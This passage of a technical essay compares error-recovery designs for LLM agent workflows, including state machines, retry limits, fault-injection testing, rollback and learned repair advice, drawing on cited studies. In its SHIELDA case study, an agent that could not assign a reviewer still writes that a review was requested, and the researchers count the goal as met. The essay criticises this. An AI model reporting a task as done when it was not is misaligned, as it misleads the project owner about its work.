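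Loops between error states are harder to prevent, because each state can stay within its own limit while the run never ends. Suppose one error state repairs a malformed argument and clears its counter when the service accepts the call. The call then times out, and the timeout state clears its own counter and restarts the step. If the model makes the original mistake again, the cycle repeats with both counters at zero. StateFlow's cap on total transitions would stop this loop.

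*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 infinite-loop failures in published agent code. In every case, the repeated path lacked a strong limit. Retries, tool calls and conversations between agents accounted for 47 of the failures. In one program, a planner kept asking the model for a new plan until it could parse the reply, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens.

Agents can also chain recovery steps without designed error states. *Taxi* (2026) sorts the steps of four agents that examined flagged code into eight behaviours. It finds that Gemini 2.5 Pro characteristically followed error recovery with more error recovery. This doesn't show how often designed error states would loop, but a limit on the whole run would be useful with or without them.

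### Testing each step and category

A developer can test an error state by injecting a fault, but has to specify where the fault happens as well as what it is. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool whose rules can select a phase of the work, an agent and a type of call, along with a fault such as a timeout or a rate limit. The approach in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) can also target a particular call in a sequence, so a developer could test the first and third calls to the same tool separately.

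A workflow with five steps and four error categories has 20 step-category pairs to test. One run per pair isn't enough because a model may behave differently each time. Ten runs per pair would take 200 runs, while a single category would take 50. Even ten runs can miss a serious problem. An error state that fails in a quarter of runs would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

*AgentCheck* (2026), a system for testing agents, has ten tests for each of twelve fault types, or 120 for each agent configuration. Running the full set at each of five steps would take 600 tests. A developer also can't assume that an agent that handles one fault type will handle another. In *AgentCheck*'s results, averaged over five configurations, agents passed all ten tests for one fault type but only 4.2 of ten for another.

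Some planned tests never happen because the agent doesn't call the faulty tool. Kraishan targeted two types of fault at tools on each task's expected route, but the faults fired in only 71% and 74% of trials. At the lower rate, a developer would need about 280 runs to average ten usable runs for each of the 20 pairs. The test program also has to record whether the fault fired, as the program in *When Agentic Executions Fail* does. Otherwise, it could count a run with no fault as a successful recovery.

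Tests with one fault per run may never trigger the transitions between error states. Testing every ordered pair of categories at every step would add 80 combinations, or 800 runs at ten runs per combination. A developer would probably have to limit testing to the most likely or most harmful sequences.

Dividing errors among more states also leaves fewer examples for judging whether each state works. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) shows the same problem in state machines built automatically from recorded agent runs. Its method merges all the points that follow the same type of action, and it needed 7 to 43 states for each of twelve datasets. On one dataset, it used 25 states, while an older algorithm had 62,495 when it reached its time limit. Most of the older algorithm's states had too few observations for reliable predictions.

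Suppose the workflow has 1,000 errors a month and recovers from half of them. If four error states share the errors equally, each gets 250, and the margin of error on its monthly recovery rate is about 6 percentage points. With 20 error states, each gets 50 errors and the margin rises to about 14 points. Measuring each state's recovery rate as precisely as with four states would then take about five months of data instead of one.

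### Renaming and merging categories

Developers also have to maintain category names, because recovery rules and old records depend on them. For example, CloudCruise's documentation says the company has replaced ACCOUNT_LOGGED_OUT with AUTHENTICATION_ERROR and INCORRECT_FORM_INPUTS with INCORRECT_INPUTS. Records of old runs may keep the previous names, and recovery rules still accept the old names that CloudCruise supports, so customers don't have to rewrite their rules.

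This is convenient for customers, but the company has to keep both sets of names working. A report that counts failures by category also has to combine the old and new names, or it would show one problem disappearing and another appearing on the day of the change.

Merging categories is easier than splitting them, because a program can translate each old label into the merged one. When a category is split, the old label doesn't show which of the new categories applies, so somebody has to reread the old failures or start the count again.

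When a failure matches none of a customer's approved error codes, CloudCruise can suggest a new one, but a person has to approve it before it takes effect, which helps keep the list from growing unnoticed. Obsolete options are also a nuisance. The documentation still includes a separate setting for recovering from forced two-factor enrolment, but it no longer has any effect, so a customer who found it in an old configuration could easily misunderstand what it does.

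### More states at a lower running cost

A larger workflow isn't necessarily more expensive to run. Wu and colleagues compared two versions of StateFlow on ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. The original workflow had seven states besides the start and end. Three of them combined going somewhere with doing something to an object, and the larger version gave each of these actions its own state. GPT-3.5 attempted each of the 134 tasks three times:

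| | 7 states | 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 91.7% | 100% |
| Clean an object | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| Heat an object | 85.5% | 94.2% |
| Cool an object | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| Move two objects | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| All tasks | 83.3% | 88.8% |
| Cost | $2.6 | $2.2 |

The ten-state version solved more tasks and cost 15% less. Each call to the model includes only the current state's instructions, so adding states doesn't have to make the prompts longer. In the database workflow, for example, the longest instructions were 400 tokens, compared with 2,043 for the ReAct prompt.

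This saving depends on how the program builds its prompts. With GPT-3.5, the database workflow cost $5.59 instead of $3.82 in the variant that leaves every state's instructions in the conversation. Wu and colleagues warn that this variant may not suit tasks with many turns, such as ALFWorld's, because the instructions would keep accumulating.

With ten states, the agent did slightly worse on two of the six task types. The percentages correspond to one fewer success in 54 attempts at the lamp tasks and two fewer in 51 attempts at moving two objects, so these declines could easily be chance. The overall gain of 22 successes in 402 attempts is more convincing, although repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent.

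Wu and colleagues also counted failed tasks by the state in which they ended. The total fell from 21 to 13, mostly because fewer runs ended while the agent was looking for an object or picking it up. Two of the 13 failures ended in the error state, where the agent puts down an object it picked up by mistake. None had ended there before. Two cases are too few to show that the change caused a new problem, but they show that a run can get stuck in an error state.

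The three new states in this experiment divided ordinary work into steps whose order the designer knew in advance. For example, an agent has to find an apple before picking it up. The experiment didn't test finer error categories. A workflow with several error states would have to identify what went wrong before choosing between them.

The number of branches from each state may matter more than the number of states when a model has to follow the transition rules itself. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave models all the rules of an invented state machine and asked them to track its state after each action. One machine had 2 states and 40 actions, and another had 40 states and 2 actions, so both had 80 transitions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got all 50 steps of a task right in 100% of runs with the 40-state machine, but in only about 50% with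 the 2-state machine.

Samiei and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones. Four error categories would add only four branches to each step, so the effect might be small. Newer models may not have the same difficulty. This problem also wouldn't arise in a workflow where ordinary code chooses the transitions.

### State machines written by models

A model can write the extra states and transitions, which would reduce the work of adding them, but somebody still has to check the result. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 80 state machines from software embedded in devices such as thermostats and cars. The machines averaged 7.73 states and 14.05 transitions. When turning written requirements into diagrams, the five general-purpose models included 72% to 76% of the expected states and 56% to 69% of the expected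 transitions.

Huang and colleagues then examined 50 incorrect outputs from the state-machine tasks. In 22% of them, the model oversimplified the transitions. In one case, the requirements specified different states for successful and failed loading, with a timed retry after a failure, but the model reduced them to a general sequence of stages. In an agent workflow, a missing retry would be easy to overlook because the workflow would run normally until a fault occurred.

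Another 14% of the outputs had needless hierarchy. In one, the model took a simple, flat set of states, grouped several of them inside larger states and added substates that the reference design didn't have. A statechart can remove repeated arrows, but a model may add enclosing states that serve no purpose.

In 32% of the outputs, the model checked a condition at the wrong point. One device was supposed to reset itself if its first connection timed out, but only log a warning if a later connection did. The model moved the device to its disconnected state before checking whether this was the first connection. An agent workflow with a similar mistake could retry a payment before checking whether the first attempt had gone through.

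These percentages come from a sample of incorrect outputs, so they don't show how often models make each mistake overall. The reference diagrams may also have favoured DeepSeek-V3.2, which generated the first versions from existing code before human reviewers corrected them. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the highest score for including the right states.

Guards may be even harder for models to write than transitions. Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models*, asked two older models to design state machines from eight written descriptions, most of them coursework problems such as a dishwasher or a chess clock. The F1 scores with a single prompt were:

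| Part of the state machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| States | .90 | .80 |
| Transitions | .75 | .57 |
| Guards | .56 | .23 |
| History states | .25 | .43 |

Part of the fall comes from the scoring, which counts a guard as wrong if its transition is wrong. The history-state scores are also very uncertain because most of the machines had only one history state, and current models would probably do much better overall. But the results suggest a possible drawback of storing retry counts as variables. This reduces the number of states in the diagram but moves the retry limits into the guards, which these models often got wrong.

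Models can also create too many states. *MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) used a model to design state machines for teams of agents. The first versions often failed because of the excess states, many of which were redundant. A model then compared every pair of states and merged those whose agents didn't have distinct roles, until no more could be merged. Performance fell without this step.

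A more useful test for error states would be whether two states have the same recovery action, limit and next step. If they do, the developer can merge them and record the failure label as a variable.

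## Designs that give specific recovery with few error states

A workflow can merge its error states and still keep recovery specific. If the program records the failure label as a variable, a single error state can use it to look up the right action in a table. Other designs barely use labels and choose an action based on how disruptive the action is, which part of the task failed, or a model's answer. Most of these designs still need to tell failures apart, but doing so no longer adds states to the diagram.

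### A table of recovery patterns

The most detailed table comes from *SHIELDA*, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025). They reviewed 55 studies and listed 36 types of exception, their word for a failure, across 12 components of an agent, such as its goal, memory, tools and external systems. They also recorded whether each type arises during reasoning and planning, execution, or both.

When a step fails, the workflow does the following:

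1. A classifier labels the exception with its type, component and phase.
2. The program looks up the type in a registry, which lists a recovery pattern for it.
3. An executor carries out the pattern.
4. If the pattern fails, an escalation controller looks for a deeper cause or hands the problem to a person, another agent or a backup module.

Each pattern has three parts. Local handling deals with the failed operation, for example by retrying it. Flow control determines whether the agent continues, skips the step or aborts. State recovery leaves everything as it is, rolls the agent back to a checkpoint, or compensates for an outside effect with a reversing action. Here are four of the published patterns:

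| Exception type | Local handling | Flow control | State recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool invocation exception | Retry with backoff | Continue | None |
| Faulty task structuring | Repair the plan | Abort | None |
| Memory poisoning | Reset the memory | Abort | Roll back |
| Click on the wrong interface element | Escalate to a person | Skip | Compensate |

Forty kinds of local handling and three options for each of the other two parts allow 360 combinations, and the registry contains 48 of them. Several exception types can share a pattern, and a developer can change the response to a failure by editing one row.

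This keeps the diagram small, but there is still a lot to write and test. The classifier also has to choose among 36 labels, and models mostly failed to pick the right one from ATBench's 14 failure modes. Zhou and colleagues don't measure how often their classifier is right.

Even 36 types don't always separate failures that need different actions. A "tool invocation exception" can be a call to the wrong tool, a malformed argument or a valid call that timed out. The registry's first response to all three is to retry with backoff, which makes sense only for the timeout. Some types also overlap, so malformed JSON fits both "output validation failure" and "output handling exception".

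### From a refused upload to a faulty plan

Zhou and colleagues tested the design on one failure by AutoPR, an open-source agent that proposes code changes on GitHub. They asked it to add a user as a reviewer and then edit the project's README to say that a review had been requested. The agent planned three edits, including one to the project's automation file, so that GitHub would assign the reviewer automatically. GitHub rejected the upload because the agent lacked permission to change automation files.

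The 36 types don't include a permission error, so the researchers classed this one as a "protocol mismatch". The registry's pattern for that type is to switch to an older protocol, but the first response in the case study is a retry with backoff. GitHub would have refused every retry with the same permission error.

The escalation controller then takes the file's name from the error message and traces it through the logs to the agent's plan. This changes the label to "faulty task structuring", for which the recovery pattern is to repair the plan and abandon the current attempt. The agent receives a new prompt with the original request, a ban on editing automation files and a suggestion to mention the user in the text of the proposal instead. Its second plan avoids the forbidden file, and GitHub accepts the result.

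It helps that a label can change during recovery. Here it changed from "protocol mismatch", which described what GitHub did, to "faulty task structuring", which described why. A workflow that locked the label when it entered the error state could not have made that change.

This is very weak evidence, though. It comes from one failure, which the researchers wrote the prompt to provoke, and they simulated the logging component by reading the logs by hand. They did not compare the procedure with a simpler method. GitHub's error message included both the file name and the missing permission, so an agent given only that message might have made the same repair. A single case can show that the procedure is possible, but not how often it would help or trace a failure to the wrong cause.

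The recovery is also debatable. In the second plan, the agent created a text file that mentioned the user and wrote in the README that a review had been requested. It couldn't assign a reviewer because the researchers had made up the username, yet they count this as fulfilling the original goal. A project owner who read the README would probably disagree. An agent that stopped and reported the problem, which is how Woo and colleagues treat permission errors, would have served the owner better.

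### Escalating by cost

A workflow can also choose a recovery action without knowing the cause, by trying the least disruptive one first. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes a strict version of this for workflows in which the plan is a fixed graph of steps. It has three levels:

| Level | What changes | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Local retry | Nothing | Network faults and timeouts |
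| Local patch | The settings of the failed step | Authentication errors and output that breaks the step's requirements |
| Replan | The whole plan, which gets a new version number | Missing dependencies and invalid plans |

The workflow must exhaust each level of recovery before it moves to the next. Code enforces this with a marker on every step, which changes from "pristine" to "retried" to "patched". The program rejects a patch for a step that it hasn't retried, and a replan until every failed step is marked "patched". A model may help diagnose the failure, but it can't go directly to a new plan.

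When the cause of a failure is unclear, it makes sense to try the fastest recovery action first. Suppose a retry takes five seconds and a replan takes two minutes. Retrying first saves time on average if it works more than about 4% of the time (5/120 ≈ 0.04). Few classifiers would be worth building just to avoid a five-second delay.

The order also makes it easy to limit how long recovery takes. A step with a one-minute timeout and three retries can run for at most four minutes. Wei proves that every step of a valid plan ends within a limited time, but the proof covers only one version of the plan, so a designer still needs to limit the number of replans.

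The ban on skipping levels works badly for permission errors. The protocol assigns authentication errors to the patch level, presumably because new credentials might fix them, but the program rejects a patch until it has retried the step. If the service has refused access, that retry is certain to fail. AutoPR's rejected upload needed a new plan, so under this protocol the workflow would first have to make a useless retry and then a useless patch, even though the error message showed that neither would work.

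This waste hardly matters for a quick read-only call. It matters more when failed attempts can lock an account or a timed-out payment may have gone through, because the action that uses the fewest resources is then not the safest. Wei's design partly allows for this by classifying steps according to their side effects. Steps that write or delete data get smaller retry budgets, and the workflow can pause for a person's approval before a risky step.

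The program could fix the permission case by marking the retry level as exhausted whenever the error code shows that the same call can't succeed. This would need only one extra distinction, the same one that a typed error's retry flag makes, and it couldn't lengthen recovery because it only removes attempts.

Wei's paper is a design proposal with no results. It includes a plan for a 50-task experiment that would compare retrying alone, retrying with patches, and all three levels. This would measure what each level adds, but testing whether the ban on skipping levels is worth keeping would require another group, in which the workflow could skip a level when the signal was clear.

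### Staying in place or going back

Some workflows use their ordinary states to recover from errors. Zhang and colleagues' *MetaAgent*, in which a model designs the state machine, pairs each working agent with a "condition verifier", a model that compares the agent's output with written conditions for leaving the state. If a condition holds, the workflow moves to the state assigned to that condition, which can be an earlier one. If none holds, the workflow stays in the same state and the verifier gives the agent feedback for another attempt. A cap on interactions stops a run that never satisfies any condition.

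Suppose a testing agent finds that a program is missing a function. The workflow returns to the coding state, where the agent that wrote the program receives the bug report. The verifier chooses where to send the work, which is similar to choosing a failure category, though it doesn't name one. A coding bug and a misunderstood requirement can go back to different states without either needing its own error state.

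Zhang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o and then removed the ability to return to earlier states. In a separate test, they left out the step that merges surplus states:

| Tasks | Full system | No return to earlier states | No merging of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Machine learning | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Creative writing | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
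| Graduate-level science questions | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The biggest effect was on software. The agents built five programs, each with four checks, so the scores correspond to 17 of 20 checks with the full system and 7 of 20 without returns. Without returns, a tester could find a bug but could not send it back to the programmer. The difference on the science questions is about four answers out of 198, which could easily be chance.

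These results make sense if going back helps mainly when a later step can expose an earlier mistake. Running a program often reveals a bug, but a wrong answer to a science question may look fine at every stage. The researchers didn't test removing the option to stay in place, so its contribution is unknown.

The verifier adds a model call after each attempt, but the system still used fewer tokens on the software tasks than MetaGPT, a human-designed system with a fixed sequence of stages. It used 47,752 tokens, including those for designing the state machine, compared with 60,237 for MetaGPT. One likely weakness is that the verifier has the same role instructions as the agent it checks, so it may make the same mistake about the task.

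### Rolling back one subtask

Going back to an earlier state doesn't undo what later steps have already done. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a scheduling assistant. One subtask reads people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and the next picks a time and sends invitations. If the calendar data is out of date, the program can restore the first subtask and run it again, but the invitations already sent may be for a time that isn't on the new list.

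DART decides how far to roll back in four steps:

1. Identify the exact subtask that failed, including the item it was working on and whether it was a repeat. If this is unclear, don't attempt a local rollback.
2. Find the points in that subtask from which it could resume without reopening other work.
3. Collect the checkpoints saved at those points and at the subtask's start.
4. Restore the newest one, unless a later subtask has already used the output or the rollback would cross an effect that the developer has marked as irreversible. If every checkpoint fails this test, rerun the whole task.

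Timeouts, missing inputs and refused actions all go through the same four steps. The outcome depends on where the failure happened and what else relies on the result, and hardly at all on the failure category.

The researchers injected failures into three kinds of task. The most demanding cases involved failures after the agent had already committed some of its progress. The table gives the median number of actions that each method had to repeat:

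| Recovery method | Navigation | Scheduling | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole task | 18 | 29 | 16.5 |
| Return to a fixed earlier stage | 4 | Not tested | 5 |
| Restart the failed subtask from its beginning | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| DART | 1 | 1 | 2 |

DART also reached the next milestone much sooner after a failure. In the scheduling tasks, for example, it took about 1.1 seconds, compared with 34.7 seconds for a full rerun. Every method with a number in the table completed all of its cases, so DART repeated less work than returning to a fixed stage but didn't finish more tasks. For ordinary failures, it repeated as many actions as restarting the subtask did.

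Yang and colleagues also compared DART with recovery built on LangGraph's checkpoints. LangGraph's version failed in the demanding scheduling cases, where DART succeeded. In the other three comparisons, both succeeded, and LangGraph's version repeated as many actions as DART or fewer.

The main risk of local rollback is leaving the task in an inconsistent state. An audit of 47 of DART's recovery decisions found that none of the 35 rollbacks it allowed were unsafe and none of the 12 it blocked were blocked needlessly. The samples are small, so the true rates could still be as high as about 8% for unsafe rollbacks and 22% for needless blocks.

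Rerunning the whole task, the fallback that Yang and colleagues describe as always safe, would send a second set of invitations in their own example. Once a task has affected the outside world, asking a person is probably a better last resort.

DART also does not address the cause of a failure. Full reruns succeeded every time in the tests, so the injected faults evidently cleared when the agent tried again, but a refused permission would persist. The design requires a visible failure signal, and a developer has to specify each subtask's boundaries, its inputs and outputs, and the effects that the program may undo. Writing these specifications replaces maintaining failure categories and could easily be as much work.

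### Advice learned from earlier recoveries

A fixed rule can help in one run and do harm in another, even when the same signal triggers it. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu et al., 2026) describes a monitor that warned an agent whenever a web page stayed unchanged. In one shopping task, the warning got the agent out of a search loop. In another, the agent had just selected the correct product options, which also left the page unchanged. After the warning, the agent left the page, lost the selections and bought the product without them.

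Sentry leaves more of the decision to a model. It has three broad failure types and only two repair routes. An invalid action goes to "hard repair", in which the agent receives the required format and must return a corrected action. The other two types are progress failures, such as loops, and reasoning failures, such as claims that the agent's observations don't support. Both go to "soft repair":

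1. A model examines the last five steps and diagnoses the failure, with a broad type and some narrower labels.
2. The program retrieves up to five lessons from earlier recoveries that had the same type and at least one matching label.
3. The agent receives the diagnosis and the lessons, and continues the task.
4. Ten steps later, a model judges whether the agent has recovered. If it has, the program saves a new lesson.

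The narrower labels select advice but don't affect the route. If no lesson has a matching label, the program uses the most recent ones for the broad type. A wrong narrow label therefore leads to less relevant advice, whereas in a workflow with many error states it could trigger the wrong recovery action.

Ji and colleagues tested Sentry with Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, on shopping, tasks across several apps, software repair and recorded website tasks. They compared it with four other systems that monitor an agent and intervene:

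| | WebShop, average reward | AppWorld, checks passed | SWE-bench Lite, issues resolved | Mind2Web Replay, steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.170 | 25.6% | 20% | 42.0% |
| Best other monitor | 0.264 | 27.6% | 24% | 68.7% |
| Sentry | 0.468 | 38.5% | 30% | 73.6% |

With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, Sentry also beat the other monitors, though by only 8% on the website tasks. Neither model is close to the strongest now available, and a stronger agent would probably make fewer of the mistakes that Sentry repairs.

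One of the paper's smaller tests comes close to the missing experiment on how finely to divide failures. It kept the repair routes the same and changed only how the program chose lessons. Choosing by broad type alone lowered scores by about 11%, averaged over the shopping and website tasks. Ignoring the type as well lowered them by about 19%, and picking lessons at random by about 29%. The same small model assigned the labels, so these figures include the effect of its mistakes. This is fairly good evidence that fine labels can help when used to select information for the agent, but it doesn't show that each label should have its own state.

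The check on whether the agent needed help mattered even more. Without it, the average reward on WebShop fell to 0.136, lower than with no monitor, and the score on AppWorld also fell below the unassisted agent's.

To measure the effect of single interventions, the researchers copied 200 runs just before Sentry applied a soft repair. One copy received the repair and the other continued without it. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of the copies with the repair and 33.5% of those without. The final score was higher with the repair in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and lower in 25. So about one intervention in eight left the agent worse off, although some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

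In these tests, the same model that ran the agent also judged whether the agent had recovered. In the cases they checked, human annotators agreed with 81.8% of its judgements about recovery and 86.0% of its decisions about whether to intervene.

### Waiting before helping

A third of the unassisted copies recovered, so some of Sentry's help was unnecessary. Agents recovered without help from about half of the errors that Duan and colleagues studied. Many of these recoveries took only a few steps. In one run, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

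In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of noticing the error. For instance, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product from what it already knows. A monitor that waited for the agent to acknowledge its mistake would miss nearly a quarter of the recoveries in progress.

Duan and colleagues propose ReCoF, a method that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover without help. It uses the task's goal and up to five recent steps, including any screenshots. Models trained on past runs predict recovery from patterns that preceded it in those runs, and a language model estimates how hard the current error is for this agent. ReCoF then weights the trained models' predictions according to that estimate. If it predicts recovery, the workflow waits. Otherwise, the workflow may intervene.

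This gives two failure categories, defined by whether the agent is likely to recover on its own rather than by what went wrong. ReCoF's predictions scored 9% higher than the best alternative on a measure that gives equal weight to recoveries and non-recoveries. That score doesn't measure whether the help would work, and some errors that an agent can't fix alone can't be fixed with any help the workflow can offer either.

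A developer could get part of the benefit from a simpler rule that lets the agent take a few steps before the workflow intervenes. Under either approach, the decision to wait should depend on what the agent can do in the meantime. Waiting does little harm while an agent is browsing, but if its next action could send a payment, the workflow should intervene even when the agent is likely to recover.

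### How the designs compare

The designs differ most in how far a developer can predict what they will do:

| Design | What determines the recovery | Would the same failure get the same response? | If nobody foresaw the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of patterns | The exception type | If the classifier is consistent | Escalates, or uses the wrong pattern |
| Three levels | The attempts already made | Yes | Tries each level in turn |
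| Return to an earlier state | A model's reading of written conditions | Usually | Tries again until it reaches the cap |
| Subtask rollback | What depends on the failed subtask | Yes | Restores a checkpoint or reruns the task |
| Learned advice | A model's diagnosis and the stored lessons | Not as the lessons change | Gives general or loosely related advice |

The three-level protocol is probably the easiest to test. A five-step workflow has 15 combinations of step and level, always in the same order. With SHIELDA's 36 types, the same workflow has up to 180 combinations of step and type, though many could never occur. Subtask rollback needs tests for every point where one subtask uses another's output, so the amount of testing depends on how connected the subtasks are.

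Learned advice is the hardest to test beforehand because the system keeps changing. A developer can freeze the stored lessons, but this can reduce performance. On shopping tasks that Sentry hadn't seen before, its average reward was 0.495 when it could keep adding lessons, 0.364 with frozen lessons, and 0.251 with no lessons.

Sentry used 54% more tokens than the unassisted agent across the four benchmarks. It shortened the average run by 46 seconds on AppWorld and 32 seconds on software repair, probably because the agent spent less time in loops, but lengthened it by 46 seconds on the website tasks. The three-level protocol needs no classifier, so its runtime overhead is mostly wasted attempts. Developing it is the larger burden. Wei estimates the full design would take 3,300 to 6,500 lines of code, compared with 300 to 500 for a simple agent loop.

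Recovery copes better with unforeseen failures when it doesn't depend on having a name for the failure. The three-level protocol and subtask rollback can respond to a new error as long as something signals it. *MetaAgent*'s verifier and Sentry's monitor use a model to examine the agent's work, so they can also catch some failures that produce no error message, but they can interrupt an agent that is doing fine.

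These designs can be combined. A program could use error codes to rule out useless or unsafe retries, try the remaining actions that take little compute, and call a model only if those fail. No one seems to have tested this combination against a single error state with good instructions.

### What current frameworks distinguish

Most published agents use simpler designs than these. Wei surveyed 70 open-source projects and found that about 60% relied on a plain agent loop, while only about 10% had an explicit state machine. Endless or unproductive recovery loops appeared in three of the four projects that used graphs of steps and in none of the seven with state machines, but these numbers are small and Wei describes the classification as subjective.

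Frameworks tend to distinguish a few broad kinds of error. LangChain's advice, for example, sorts errors by whether the program, the model, the user or the developer can fix them. AWS Step Functions, Amazon's service for running workflows, lets a developer attach retry rules and fallback steps to named errors, with a wildcard for the rest. A team can start with the wildcard and name an error only when that error needs a different response.

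These frameworks help much less with deciding whether a step is safe to repeat or undo. Yang and colleagues point out that LangGraph and Step Functions can retry failed work, but don't define when restoring part of a task is still valid after later steps have used its output. Developers have to add that check themselves, and a longer list of error names wouldn't provide it.
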